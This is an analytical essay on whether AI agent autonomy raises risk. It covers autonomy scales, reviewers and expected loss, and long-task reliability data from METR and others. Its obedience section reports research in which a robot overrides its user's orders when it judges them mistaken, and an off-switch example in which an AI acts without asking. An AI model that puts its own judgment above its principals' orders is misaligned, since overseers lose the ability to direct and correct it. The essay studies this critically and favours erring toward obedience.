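| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions between agents | No limit on those interactions |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
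| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

Three researchers used this method to rate ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight received the highest autonomy rating for actions, and seven received it for human involvement because they never consulted the user. In two of the applications, the attributes conflict. GPT-Academic could run code without a protective container, but it always consulted the user. AutoTx had only ready-made tools and ran in a container, but it never consulted the user. GPT-Academic would rank higher in the Hugging Face table because it can run new code, while AutoTx would rank higher on a scale based on the user's role.

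The researchers' ratings agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a standard measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score for actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks. What an agent can do is central to the Hugging Face scale, so developers might find it hard to apply consistently. Human involvement scored 0.65, but levels of involvement can still be hard to compare. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

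These ratings could help a developer decide how much security an agent needs before anyone runs it. They are less suitable for testing whether autonomy raises risk, because they already include some of the risk. Moving an agent into a container lowers its environment rating, even if the user's role hasn't changed. If agents with higher ratings did more harm, the cause might be weaker containment rather than less human involvement.

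### More automation without less control

The Hugging Face argument assumes that a system gains control as people lose it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects that trade-off and traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At the lowest level, people make every decision. At the fifth, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at the tenth, it decides everything and ignores the person. Shneiderman proposes measuring automation and human control separately, so that a design can have a high level of both.

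A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaky hands, but the user can preview the picture, tap a different point to focus on and choose when to take the photo. Although the software does much of the work, the user still decides what the picture will look like.

Shneiderman also compares four ways of giving pain relief in hospital. A simple morphine drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control for the patient. A more automated machine could choose doses using the time of day and data from body sensors, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a hand trigger lets the patient ask for more, usually with a wait of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and a limit on the total over 1 to 4 hours. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger, so the patient can still ask for relief, and adds sensors and machine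 learning to adjust the doses and prevent an overdose. It is more automated than the simpler pump and could well be safer.

A device with little automation can also be dangerous if people can't control it, as with a land mine. Too much human control can be dangerous too, and an ignition lock helps prevent crashes by stopping a drunk person from starting a car. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes excessive automation and excessive human control as separate problems, each with its own risks.

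One objection is that the preferred pump can refuse a dose, so the patient has lost some control. The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. The Hugging Face scale records whether a person or the system determines each part of the process. Shneiderman is more concerned with whether people can understand what a machine is doing, direct it towards the result they want and correct it. Both meanings are valid, and a person can have a lot of one kind of control and little of the other.

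Shneiderman's examples also come mostly from devices with well-understood jobs. An inbox is less predictable than a lift shaft. For complex, poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman describes combining high automation with high control as a research frontier. He also calls for objective measures of control and autonomy but doesn't provide any.

Even so, the idea applies to the email agent. It could plan the site visit and draft every message, then show the manager the whole plan and send nothing until the manager agrees. On the Hugging Face scale, this multi-step agent would be two levels above a router that automatically forwards complaints. But the manager would have more control over what the agent sends than over where the router forwards a complaint.

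### The fairest version of the claim

If any step up the five-level scale counts as an increase in autonomy, an increase does not always raise the risk to people. The payment agent is lower on the scale than the isolated invoice agent but could do far more harm. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that their claim describes a general tendency and does not cover every pair of agents. The levels would still be a poor test of that tendency, because two agents at the same level can leave people with very different amounts of control.

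A broader definition also counts everything else that usually changes when companies build more autonomous agents, including greater access and weaker containment. The claim that every increase in autonomy raises the risk to people is much more plausible under this definition, and it may describe many real products. But it no longer shows that autonomy causes the added risk. If most of the danger came from access to bank accounts, a developer could reduce it by removing that access without changing the agent's autonomy.

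The claim is most likely to be true, and still be about autonomy, if an increase means removing an opportunity for a person to direct, check or stop an agent while its model, task, access and containment stay the same. This definition also fits the paper's statement that risks grow as a *user* cedes control. For example, the email agent might stop asking for approval but keep the same mailbox and sending limit. It could still send every message the manager would have approved, but it could now also send those the manager would have rejected, which is a clear reason to expect more harm.

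Involving the user doesn't always reduce risk. Feng and colleagues note that if information is too complex for the user to understand, the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Some checks also make little difference. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a simple approval from its user first. If the user would always approve, the risks are similar.

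Keeping access fixed can be unrealistic too. An agent that works while the manager sleeps can't ask for a password, so the manager may have to store it where the agent can use it. Feng and colleagues warn that storing such credentials increases the security risk. A fair comparison should attribute that added risk to autonomy, because the agent couldn't do the task alone without the password, but should exclude the risk from a bank connection that the manager happened to add in the same week.

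On this definition, giving an agent the ability to write code doesn't in itself increase its autonomy, because the agent could still need a person's approval to run each program. The danger of this new tool depends heavily on what the code can access and whether containment holds. The paper's case against fully autonomous agents therefore needs separate evidence that writing code lets agents escape the limits people set.

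## What it means for risk to rise at every step

Suppose the office manager at a company that rents out flats lets the email agent send messages without approval and changes nothing else. Whether this raises the risk to people depends on what "risk" means. Mitchell and colleagues write that the more control a user cedes, "the more risks to people arise", which literally refers to the number of risks. That number doesn't help the manager much, because ten ways to lose $5 are less worrying than one way to lose $50,000.

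Official definitions of risk instead combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), a legal analysis, quotes definitions of this kind from the EU's AI law and from the US standards agency NIST. Similarly, one of the metrics collected in *Defining AI Agents* multiplies the probability that an agent breaks its rules by the expected severity of the result.

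Someone who says that risk rises with autonomy could therefore be making any of these claims:

- The greatest harm an agent could cause, however unlikely, never falls as its autonomy rises.
- Expected harm, which is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up, rises with every increase in autonomy if nothing else changes.
- Among the agents that people actually use, the more autonomous ones do more harm on average.

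Mathematicians call a quantity monotonic if it never falls as another rises, and strictly monotonic if it rises whenever the other does. The claim about the greatest possible harm only requires risk to be monotonic. "The more control, the more risks" means that risk is strictly monotonic, so a single step that leaves risk unchanged would refute it.

### The worst case

If an agent can do everything a less autonomous agent can do, its worst possible action must be at least as bad. This is nearly true by definition, because adding possible actions can't make the worst one less bad. For example, a router can put a complaint in the wrong folder. A multi-step agent can do that too, and it may also be able to email the customer's details to a stranger.

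It does depend on the more autonomous agent keeping every option the less autonomous one has. The isolated invoice agent, for instance, has a higher autonomy level than the agent with the bank account but can't make payments. The condition can also fail when the only change is removing a reviewer. A manager who approves messages can usually edit them, and might type something disastrous that the agent would never have written, so removing the manager rules out that outcome.

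The claim that the worst case never falls is also weak, because the worst case may never rise either. A careless manager could approve the most damaging message the agent can write. The worst case is therefore the same whether or not the agent needs approval, although it is much more likely without that requirement.

Much of the Hugging Face appendix describes full autonomy by its worst case, such as unlimited potential for harmful actions. The scoring scheme in *Recursive Governance* has a similar emphasis, because its total counts both the impact score and the tools registered to an agent, including any the agent never uses.

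The worst case matters when people couldn't recover from it, even if the average loss is low. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error and lost $440 million, nearly all its capital, in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use the case to show how quickly an automated system can turn a mistake into harm. A company could reasonably reject an agent because of its worst case alone, but that doesn't mean each step in autonomy raises expected harm.

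### Expected harm with and without a reviewer

Suppose the email agent takes 100 actions and gets 2% of them wrong, and each mistake that nobody catches costs $50. Without a reviewer, the company can expect two mistakes and a loss of $100. A reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes misses 0.8 on average, so the expected loss is $40. The expected loss is $60 higher when the agent works unattended, which fits the Hugging Face argument.

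But the company could make other changes at the same time. If containment cuts the cost of a mistake to $5, perhaps because the mail server lets the agent write only to colleagues, the unattended agent loses $10. If instead a better model gets only 0.5% of actions wrong, it loses $25. Either way, the unattended agent does less harm than the original agent did with a reviewer.

These changes don't refute the claim that risk rises with all else equal, because all else wasn't equal. A reviewer would still reduce the loss from either of the improved agents:

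| Situation | Expected loss with the reviewer | Expected loss without the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | $40 | $100 |
| Containment cuts the cost of a mistake to $5 | $4 | $10 |
| Better model gets 0.5% of actions wrong | $10 | $25 |
| Original agent, but the reviewer adds mistakes to 1.5% of actions | $115 | $100 |

The last row does refute it. A reviewer might change a correct date to a wrong one, or reject a reply that a customer needed. The reviewer in the example prevents 1.2 mistakes in every 100 actions, so a reviewer who also adds more than 1.2 equally serious mistakes in every 100 does more harm than good. The model, task, access and containment are the same in both columns, yet removing the reviewer lowers the loss.

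The general rule is that removing the reviewer raises expected harm only if

*r* < *c* × *e*

where *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *r* is the rate at which the reviewer adds errors. The cost of an error doesn't appear in the rule. Containment that makes every error cheaper therefore changes how much difference the reviewer makes, but not whether the reviewer helps.

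A better model can change whether the reviewer helps. A reviewer who adds mistakes to 0.5% of actions reduces the expected loss from $100 to $65 with the original agent, but increases it from $25 to $35 with the better model. Giving the agent more autonomy by removing this reviewer can therefore raise the risk before an upgrade and lower it afterward. Experiments would have to measure how often real reviewers catch or add mistakes, and the expected loss is harder to calculate when one uncaught mistake leads to others.

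Some reviewers can only block an action, not change it. If blocking an action never hurts anyone, removing such a reviewer can't reduce harm. But doing nothing can also be harmful. If a tenant reports a smell of gas at midnight and the agent can't message the emergency engineer until the manager wakes up and approves it, the approval rule has put the tenant in danger.

Srivastava and Sah express the expected loss from one decision as a product of three quantities:

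Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm when the system has automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. For the original email agent with a reviewer, multiplying the three gives an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.4 × $50, or 40 cents per action. In the paper's own example, a lender processes 1,000 applications a month, 3% of them involve a failure, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of failures get through a highly automated process, the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers let through only 15%, it loses $225,000. These figures are assumed, not measured.

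The formula makes the all-else-equal condition explicit. Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure rate is the same at every level of automation, so automation affects only the chance that a failure leads to harm. They also assume that harm never occurs without a system failure, which excludes mistakes that a reviewer adds. Even with these assumptions, the formula doesn't prove that risk rises with automation, because the chance that a failure leads to harm would have to rise too. They expect that it does but leave this for future research to test.

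*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that risk rises with autonomy. In its model, every unreviewed action carries some expected harm, and the amount grows with the share of actions left unreviewed, because mistakes can pass through other unreviewed actions. Each increase in that share therefore adds more harm than the last. But reviewing everything isn't always the cheapest policy, because reviews cost money. When the harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. That share falls to 8% when the harm is 80% of the cost of a review, and to zero when the harm exceeds the cost.

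### Harm across real deployments

When companies give agents more autonomy, they rarely keep everything else the same. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* argues that higher autonomy is acceptable only if developers also strengthen the limits on tools, the checks before an action, the triggers for reversing a change and the records for auditors. If companies followed this advice, their most autonomous agents might do the least harm on average, even if removing the reviewer from any one of them would make it more dangerous.

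The choice of tasks can have the same effect. Suppose companies let agents work unattended on internal newsletters, where a mistake costs $5, but keep a reviewer for price quotes, where a mistake costs $50. With the figures above, the unattended agents lose $10 per 100 actions and the supervised ones lose $40. Removing the reviewer from the price quotes would raise that $40 loss to $100, even though comparing the two averages might suggest that autonomy makes agents safer.

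Real data could also make autonomy look more dangerous than it is. Companies that skip reviews may skip testing too, and highly automated systems may run into more unusual cases because they handle more decisions. Srivastava and Sah suggest that heavy automation at Knight Capital may have discouraged careful testing. They calculate that closer human oversight would have cut the firm's expected loss to about $74 million, while better testing would have cut it to $45 million with no change in automation. These numbers are only illustrative, since they rest on an assumed maximum loss of $500 million and a 98% chance of failure inferred from a single accident.

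It also matters whether researchers measure harm per action or in total. An agent that waits for approval might complete 100 actions a day, while an unattended one might complete 1,000. With the better model, the unattended agent loses $25 per 100 actions, compared with $40 for the original agent and its reviewer. But it loses $250 a day, compared with their $40. The people who receive its messages therefore suffer more harm overall, even though each message is safer.

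Srivastava and Sah estimate that a study would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, to detect a threefold difference in harm reliably. It would also need a count of the systems in use, because 20 accidents among 100 agents are much more alarming than 20 among a million. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, mostly contains events that attracted attention and doesn't record how automated each system was. Laws that require human review above a certain transaction value could allow a fairer test. Researchers could compare transactions just above the limit with those just below it, which should be similar in most other ways.

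### When obedience costs something

The email example assumes that a reviewer sometimes makes mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem, in which a person gives orders that may be mistaken and a robot can disobey them. The paper uses "robot" to mean any autonomous system.

In this model, the robot and the person both aim for what is best for the person. The person knows their own preferences, but the robot has to infer them from the orders it receives. In each round, the person orders one action, and the robot either carries it out or chooses another. Every action has features, such as a courier's price and speed. The value of an action is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it.

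A blindly obedient robot follows every order. The *autonomy advantage*, written Δ, is how much better a robot can expect to do by making its own choice:

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

E is the expected value, the average over everything that might happen. When the robot obeys, the two actions are the same, so the difference is zero. The robot can therefore gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

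Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational, which in the model means always ordering the best action. Any preferences that fit all of a rational person's orders also make the latest order the best choice, so the robot has no reason to do anything else. When a person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can learn from many orders what the person generally wants, then recognise an order that doesn't fit.

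Suppose the manager has chosen couriers fifty times, usually taking the cheapest unless the parcel was urgent. Then the manager orders a courier that is both slower and more expensive than another. The robot can't explain this choice by any preference for low prices or fast delivery, so it books the faster, cheaper courier instead. If the manager clicked on the wrong name, the robot has corrected a mistake.

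In simulations with ten possible actions in each round, the robot's advantage grew as it received more orders. The advantage took longer to appear with people who made more mistakes, because their orders were a less reliable guide to what they wanted. It was eventually larger with those people, because there were more mistakes to correct.

But the manager may have chosen the expensive courier because it was the only one that insured fragile goods. If the robot's model of the manager includes price and speed but not insurance, it will treat a sensible order as a mistake. In the simulations, robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often, and their autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues call this "rebellion regret".

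Extra features did much less damage. A robot that also considered irrelevant details, such as the colour of the courier's van, would obey more often than necessary, but it would still do better than a blindly obedient robot and would eventually gain the full advantage.

The robot can also be wrong about how often the person makes mistakes. Whether this changes its actions depends on how it estimates the person's preferences. One common method picks the preferences that make the person's past orders most likely, and a robot using it takes the same actions even if it has the wrong error rate. A wrong error rate can change what the theoretically optimal robot does, because that robot also relies on its initial beliefs about what people want.

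Milli and colleagues favour erring towards obedience because a robot's model of anything as complex as human preferences will almost certainly be wrong. A robot that obeys too often misses some chances to improve on the person's orders, but one that disobeys because its model is incomplete can leave the person worse off than if it had obeyed. In the long term, they want robots to judge for themselves when to obey.

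They also tested a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can account for each one. If the model often fails to, the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than the standard one when the model was missing features, and just as well when none were missing.

The theorem undermines the claim that every increase in autonomy makes people worse off, but the simulations give reason for caution about acting on the theorem. Neither result measures harm directly, because the autonomy advantage combines harm avoided with benefit gained and includes only effects on the person giving the orders. The model also assumes that the robot serves that person, so it doesn't cover an agent that follows a fraudster's hidden instructions.

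Even a perfectly rational person may not be the best judge of every action if the AI has information that the person lacks. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which one its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

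| Computer | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| New system | −1, because the code fails harmlessly | +5 |

Not running the code is worth zero. If the AI always asks first, the user should refuse on the old system, to avoid a crash, and agree on the new one. The average result is then (−1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.75, if the AI runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new system.

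The extra autonomy causes no extra harm in this example. Under both policies, the only loss is the −1 from running old code on the new system, and acting without permission adds the +3. The claim that risk rises at every step therefore fails even though the user always chooses rationally. But if the AI could tell the user which system the code was for, the user could approve only the matching pairs, and the average would rise to 2. Giving the user better information would be more useful than giving the AI more autonomy, as long as the user has time to read it.

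### Adding up harms to different values

The calculations so far use a single unit, either dollars or points, but the fourteen values on the Hugging Face list have no common unit. Srivastava and Sah have the same problem, because researchers comparing industries would need to put financial losses, days of harm to patients and hours of lost service on one scale.

Suppose that when the rental company's agent needs approval to act, it sends one private file to the wrong person each year and three gas warnings arrive late. Without approval, it misdirects six files but only one warning is late. Removing approval therefore adds five misdirected files a year and prevents two late warnings. If one late warning is as bad as *w* misdirected files, total harm changes by 5 − 2*w*, so it rises if *w* is less than 2.5 and falls if *w* is greater. Two people who agree on every fact about the agent can therefore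 disagree about whether it has become more dangerous, because they may choose different values of *w*.

They may not be able to settle the disagreement by finding the correct value of *w*. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that there is often no single correct set of weights for different values. Two options are *incommensurable* if neither is better and they aren't equal. One test is to improve one option slightly. If the manager can't choose between the two approval rules, and still can't after one is changed to prevent one more misdirected file, the rules were not equally good, because even a small improvement would have broken a tie.

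Some choices are clear even without exact weights. Wang draws on a model by the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, which treats each reasonable way of ranking the options as a member of a jury. Suppose every juror thinks a late gas warning is at least as bad as five misdirected files. They will all agree that removing approval has reduced total harm, even if they disagree about the exact number. If some jurors equate the warning with one file and others with ten, they will reach opposite conclusions, and there may be no fact about whether total risk has risen.

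*The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin the broader view that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. If that is true of privacy and safety, better data about agents won't let researchers add the two into a correct total. Researchers could still show that risk had risen if the outcome got worse on every value, because they wouldn't need to weigh the values against each other. But the Hugging Face appendix leaves open whether more autonomy makes things better or worse for five values.

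There is also a legal argument against adding up harms. According to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, assessors should rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately, because good protection of one right can't compensate for damage to another. Keeping personal data safe, for example, doesn't make a discriminatory credit-scoring system acceptable. The paper criticises the Canadian government's scoring tool for algorithms partly for combining different rights into a single score. Effects on fundamental rights account for at most 20 of the 126 points in the tool's impact score.

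The harm may also fall on people who don't benefit from the agent's autonomy. The manager saves time by letting the agent work unattended, but the agent sends tenants' files to strangers. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that such choices are political because the people affected have different interests and unequal power over the result.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, show how many decisions an explicit total requires. They combine many people's ability to achieve their goals into one measure for an AI system to protect. They specify that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one counts as an improvement, and that some losses to one person can't be offset by any gain to another who started with equal power. Further choices determine how strongly each principle applies. These decisions concern only one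 thing people value, their power to reach their goals. A total for the Hugging Face list would need similar decisions about fourteen values, and about how much the tenants' losses count against the manager's.

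## Accuracy and consistency over long unattended work

The Hugging Face paper rates accuracy and consistency among the values that decline as an agent gains autonomy, mainly because errors cascade over a long chain of actions. These ratings are easier to test than most because researchers can count how often agents fail and measure how much their results vary. They have run agents on hundreds of tasks of different lengths, often repeating each task several times.

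### How small errors compound

Suppose the email agent has a probability *p* of making a mistake at each step of a job. The chance that it completes *n* steps without a mistake is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If it gets 1% of steps wrong, it has about a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without a mistake, but only a 37% chance of completing 100. A lower error rate changes these odds a great deal:

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
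|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes errors a tenth as often can do a job ten times as long with about the same chance of an error-free result.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step. Its result is the chance that the whole job succeeds only if any mistake ruins the job and the agent never recovers from one.

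A mistake can ruin a whole job when later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent answers 100 unrelated emails overnight and gets 1% wrong, the manager can expect one bad reply and 99 good ones. If it takes 100 steps to arrange a site visit, an early mistake about the date can spoil everything that follows. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, makes the same distinction on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

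Correcting mistakes can help as much as avoiding them. If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine of every ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps with no uncorrected mistake rises from 37% to 90%. If a human reviewer instead corrects 60% of the mistakes and adds none, the effective error rate is 0.4% and the chance is 67%.

Only the comparison with a reviewer is about autonomy, because a long job isn't necessarily an autonomous one. A person could check all 100 steps. Because errors compound, greater autonomy makes the work less accurate when people stop correcting mistakes they would otherwise have caught.

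### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) tested whether agents fail at a constant rate, using data from METR. The data come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, in which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. Its success rate then has a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

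This simple curve fitted the results for six agents about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra adjustable number. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, that failing any of them fails the whole task, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%.

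In February 2026, Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a newer analysis that lets the failure rate change during a task. In that analysis, a shape value of 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower value means a falling one. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. If these estimates are right, an agent that gets through the early part of a task without failing is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

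A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern, as Ord had already noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on half its tasks and a 10% chance each minute on the other half. On average, it completes 63% of 10-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 39% of 20-minute tasks, because doubling the length squares the chance of success. It actually completes 47%, because most of its successes come from the easier half. The failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

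Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves of success against task length can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however precisely researchers measure them. Repeated runs are more informative, because an agent that keeps succeeding at some tasks and failing at others is probably facing tasks of unequal difficulty. Zhao reanalysed two releases of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs, and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older release, the results suggested that the rate was neither falling nor constant. The newer release was less clear, and the evidence against a constant rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times came from actual attempts.

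The rate could rise even if errors don't compound, because a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths.

Controlled experiments avoid part of this problem by making every step equally difficult. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a job that required no planning. At each turn, the model looked up a number in a dictionary and added it to a running total. Its accuracy per step fell as the job went on, and earlier mistakes in its record made later ones more likely. This effect also occurred in larger models, but it disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering.

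Asking a model to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing one model only its most recent turns helped considerably, because it saw fewer of its own mistakes. But that only works if the model doesn't need the older information. An agent arranging a site visit, for example, needs to keep track of which days the contractors have already refused.

Suppose an agent's error rate is 1% per step until its first mistake and 5% after that. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But the expected number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 2.5. The extra mistakes hardly matter if the first has already ruined the job, but they may turn a small repair into a large one if the manager could have fixed the first with an apologetic email.

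Length itself can also make agents less reliable. In Serval (2026), *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, models had to keep a written count while doing other simple work. Inserting extra blocks of text damaged the count far more than it damaged the work on each item, which suggests that a model can lose track of a job before it fails at the individual steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, reports that the failure rate accelerates during a run and that performance can collapse in as few as 16 steps when the agent directs itself.

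Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to a mistake, whereas an older GPT-4 model tended to repeat the action that had failed. The assumption that agents never recover is therefore too pessimistic, and it becomes less accurate as models improve. But accuracy still falls as runs get longer, whether the failure rate is constant, rising or falling, because even at a falling rate each extra hour adds some risk of failure, though less than the hour before.

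### Different results from the same task

An agent with a 50% success rate might always succeed at the same half of its tasks, or it might have an even chance at each one. In the first case, a manager could learn which jobs to give it, but in the second, the agent could pass a trial on Monday and fail the same job on Tuesday.

Real agents fall between these extremes. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent using the model GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found unanimous results in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, when they would have expected about 60% if each run had been independent. Running an agent twice and comparing the answers will therefore miss many mistakes, because the agent often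 makes the same one both times.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks with consequences such as refunds and changed bookings. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where they could, the researchers turned off the models' random choice of words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as small rounding differences in the computers running the model.

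They scored the consistency of each task as (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a high score doesn't mean that the agent usually succeeds.

Consistency was low across all the models, and a combined measure of reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose substantially. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt a task. Many models also gave different results when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Models became better at stating how confident they should be overall, but on the general-assistant tasks they did not become noticeably better at telling their successes from failures. An unattended agent needs that ability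 to know when to stop and ask for help.

Averages can hide this variation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when 50 tasks with recorded results were repeated, the outcome varied on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model. Tasks that had originally succeeded tended to get worse results, while those that had failed tended to get better ones. These changes almost cancelled out, so each model's average score barely moved.

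*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) investigates three possible sources of such variation: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plan the agent chooses. A manager can clarify ambiguous instructions. For example, "Book the usual contractor" may lead to different bookings on different nights if the company has used three contractors.

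These studies don't compare the same agent at different levels of autonomy, so they can't confirm that greater autonomy makes an agent less consistent. Harder work doesn't always make agents less consistent either, since some of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested became more consistent as the general-assistant tasks got harder, while others became less so. There is better evidence that inconsistency does more damage when nobody is checking the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that gets one task in ten wrong, when nobody can predict which one, may still be useful to a person who reviews its work but shouldn't act alone.

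### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR summarises an agent's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with the 131 days that METR (2026) estimated in January for the period since 2023.

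If the failure rate is constant within a task, an agent with a 27-hour horizon completes about 97% of one-hour tasks, compared with 50% for the best agent of March 2025. This gain in accuracy came from better models rather than closer supervision.

The 27-hour figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can safely work alone. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The figure is also less precise than it looks. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR's older tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. The harder tasks in the November report address that problem.

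Errors in the human times can shift every horizon at once. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error of this kind could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The rapid growth is therefore better established than any particular horizon. Equal multiples of human time don't represent equal gains in ability, because *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

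A 50% success rate can be good enough when failures are easy to notice and do little harm. A programmer can run an agent's code, see that it doesn't work and throw it away. That rate is a poor guide for a job where the manager discovers the mistake only after three contractors have arrived on the wrong day. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

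Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, though both doubled at a similar rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15. They couldn't measure a 95% horizon with confidence. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If two tasks in 100 have a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent scores only 98%.

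Any estimate for 99% therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Applying Ord's constant rate, and then the falling rate with a shape value of 0.6, to a 27-hour horizon gives very different answers:

| Required success rate | Task length with a constant failure rate | Task length with a falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
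| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |

A falling failure rate makes short tasks less reliable because more of the failures come near the beginning. These figures are only illustrations, since the shape value comes from older models. Another curve fits the older data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the falling-rate curve. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain.

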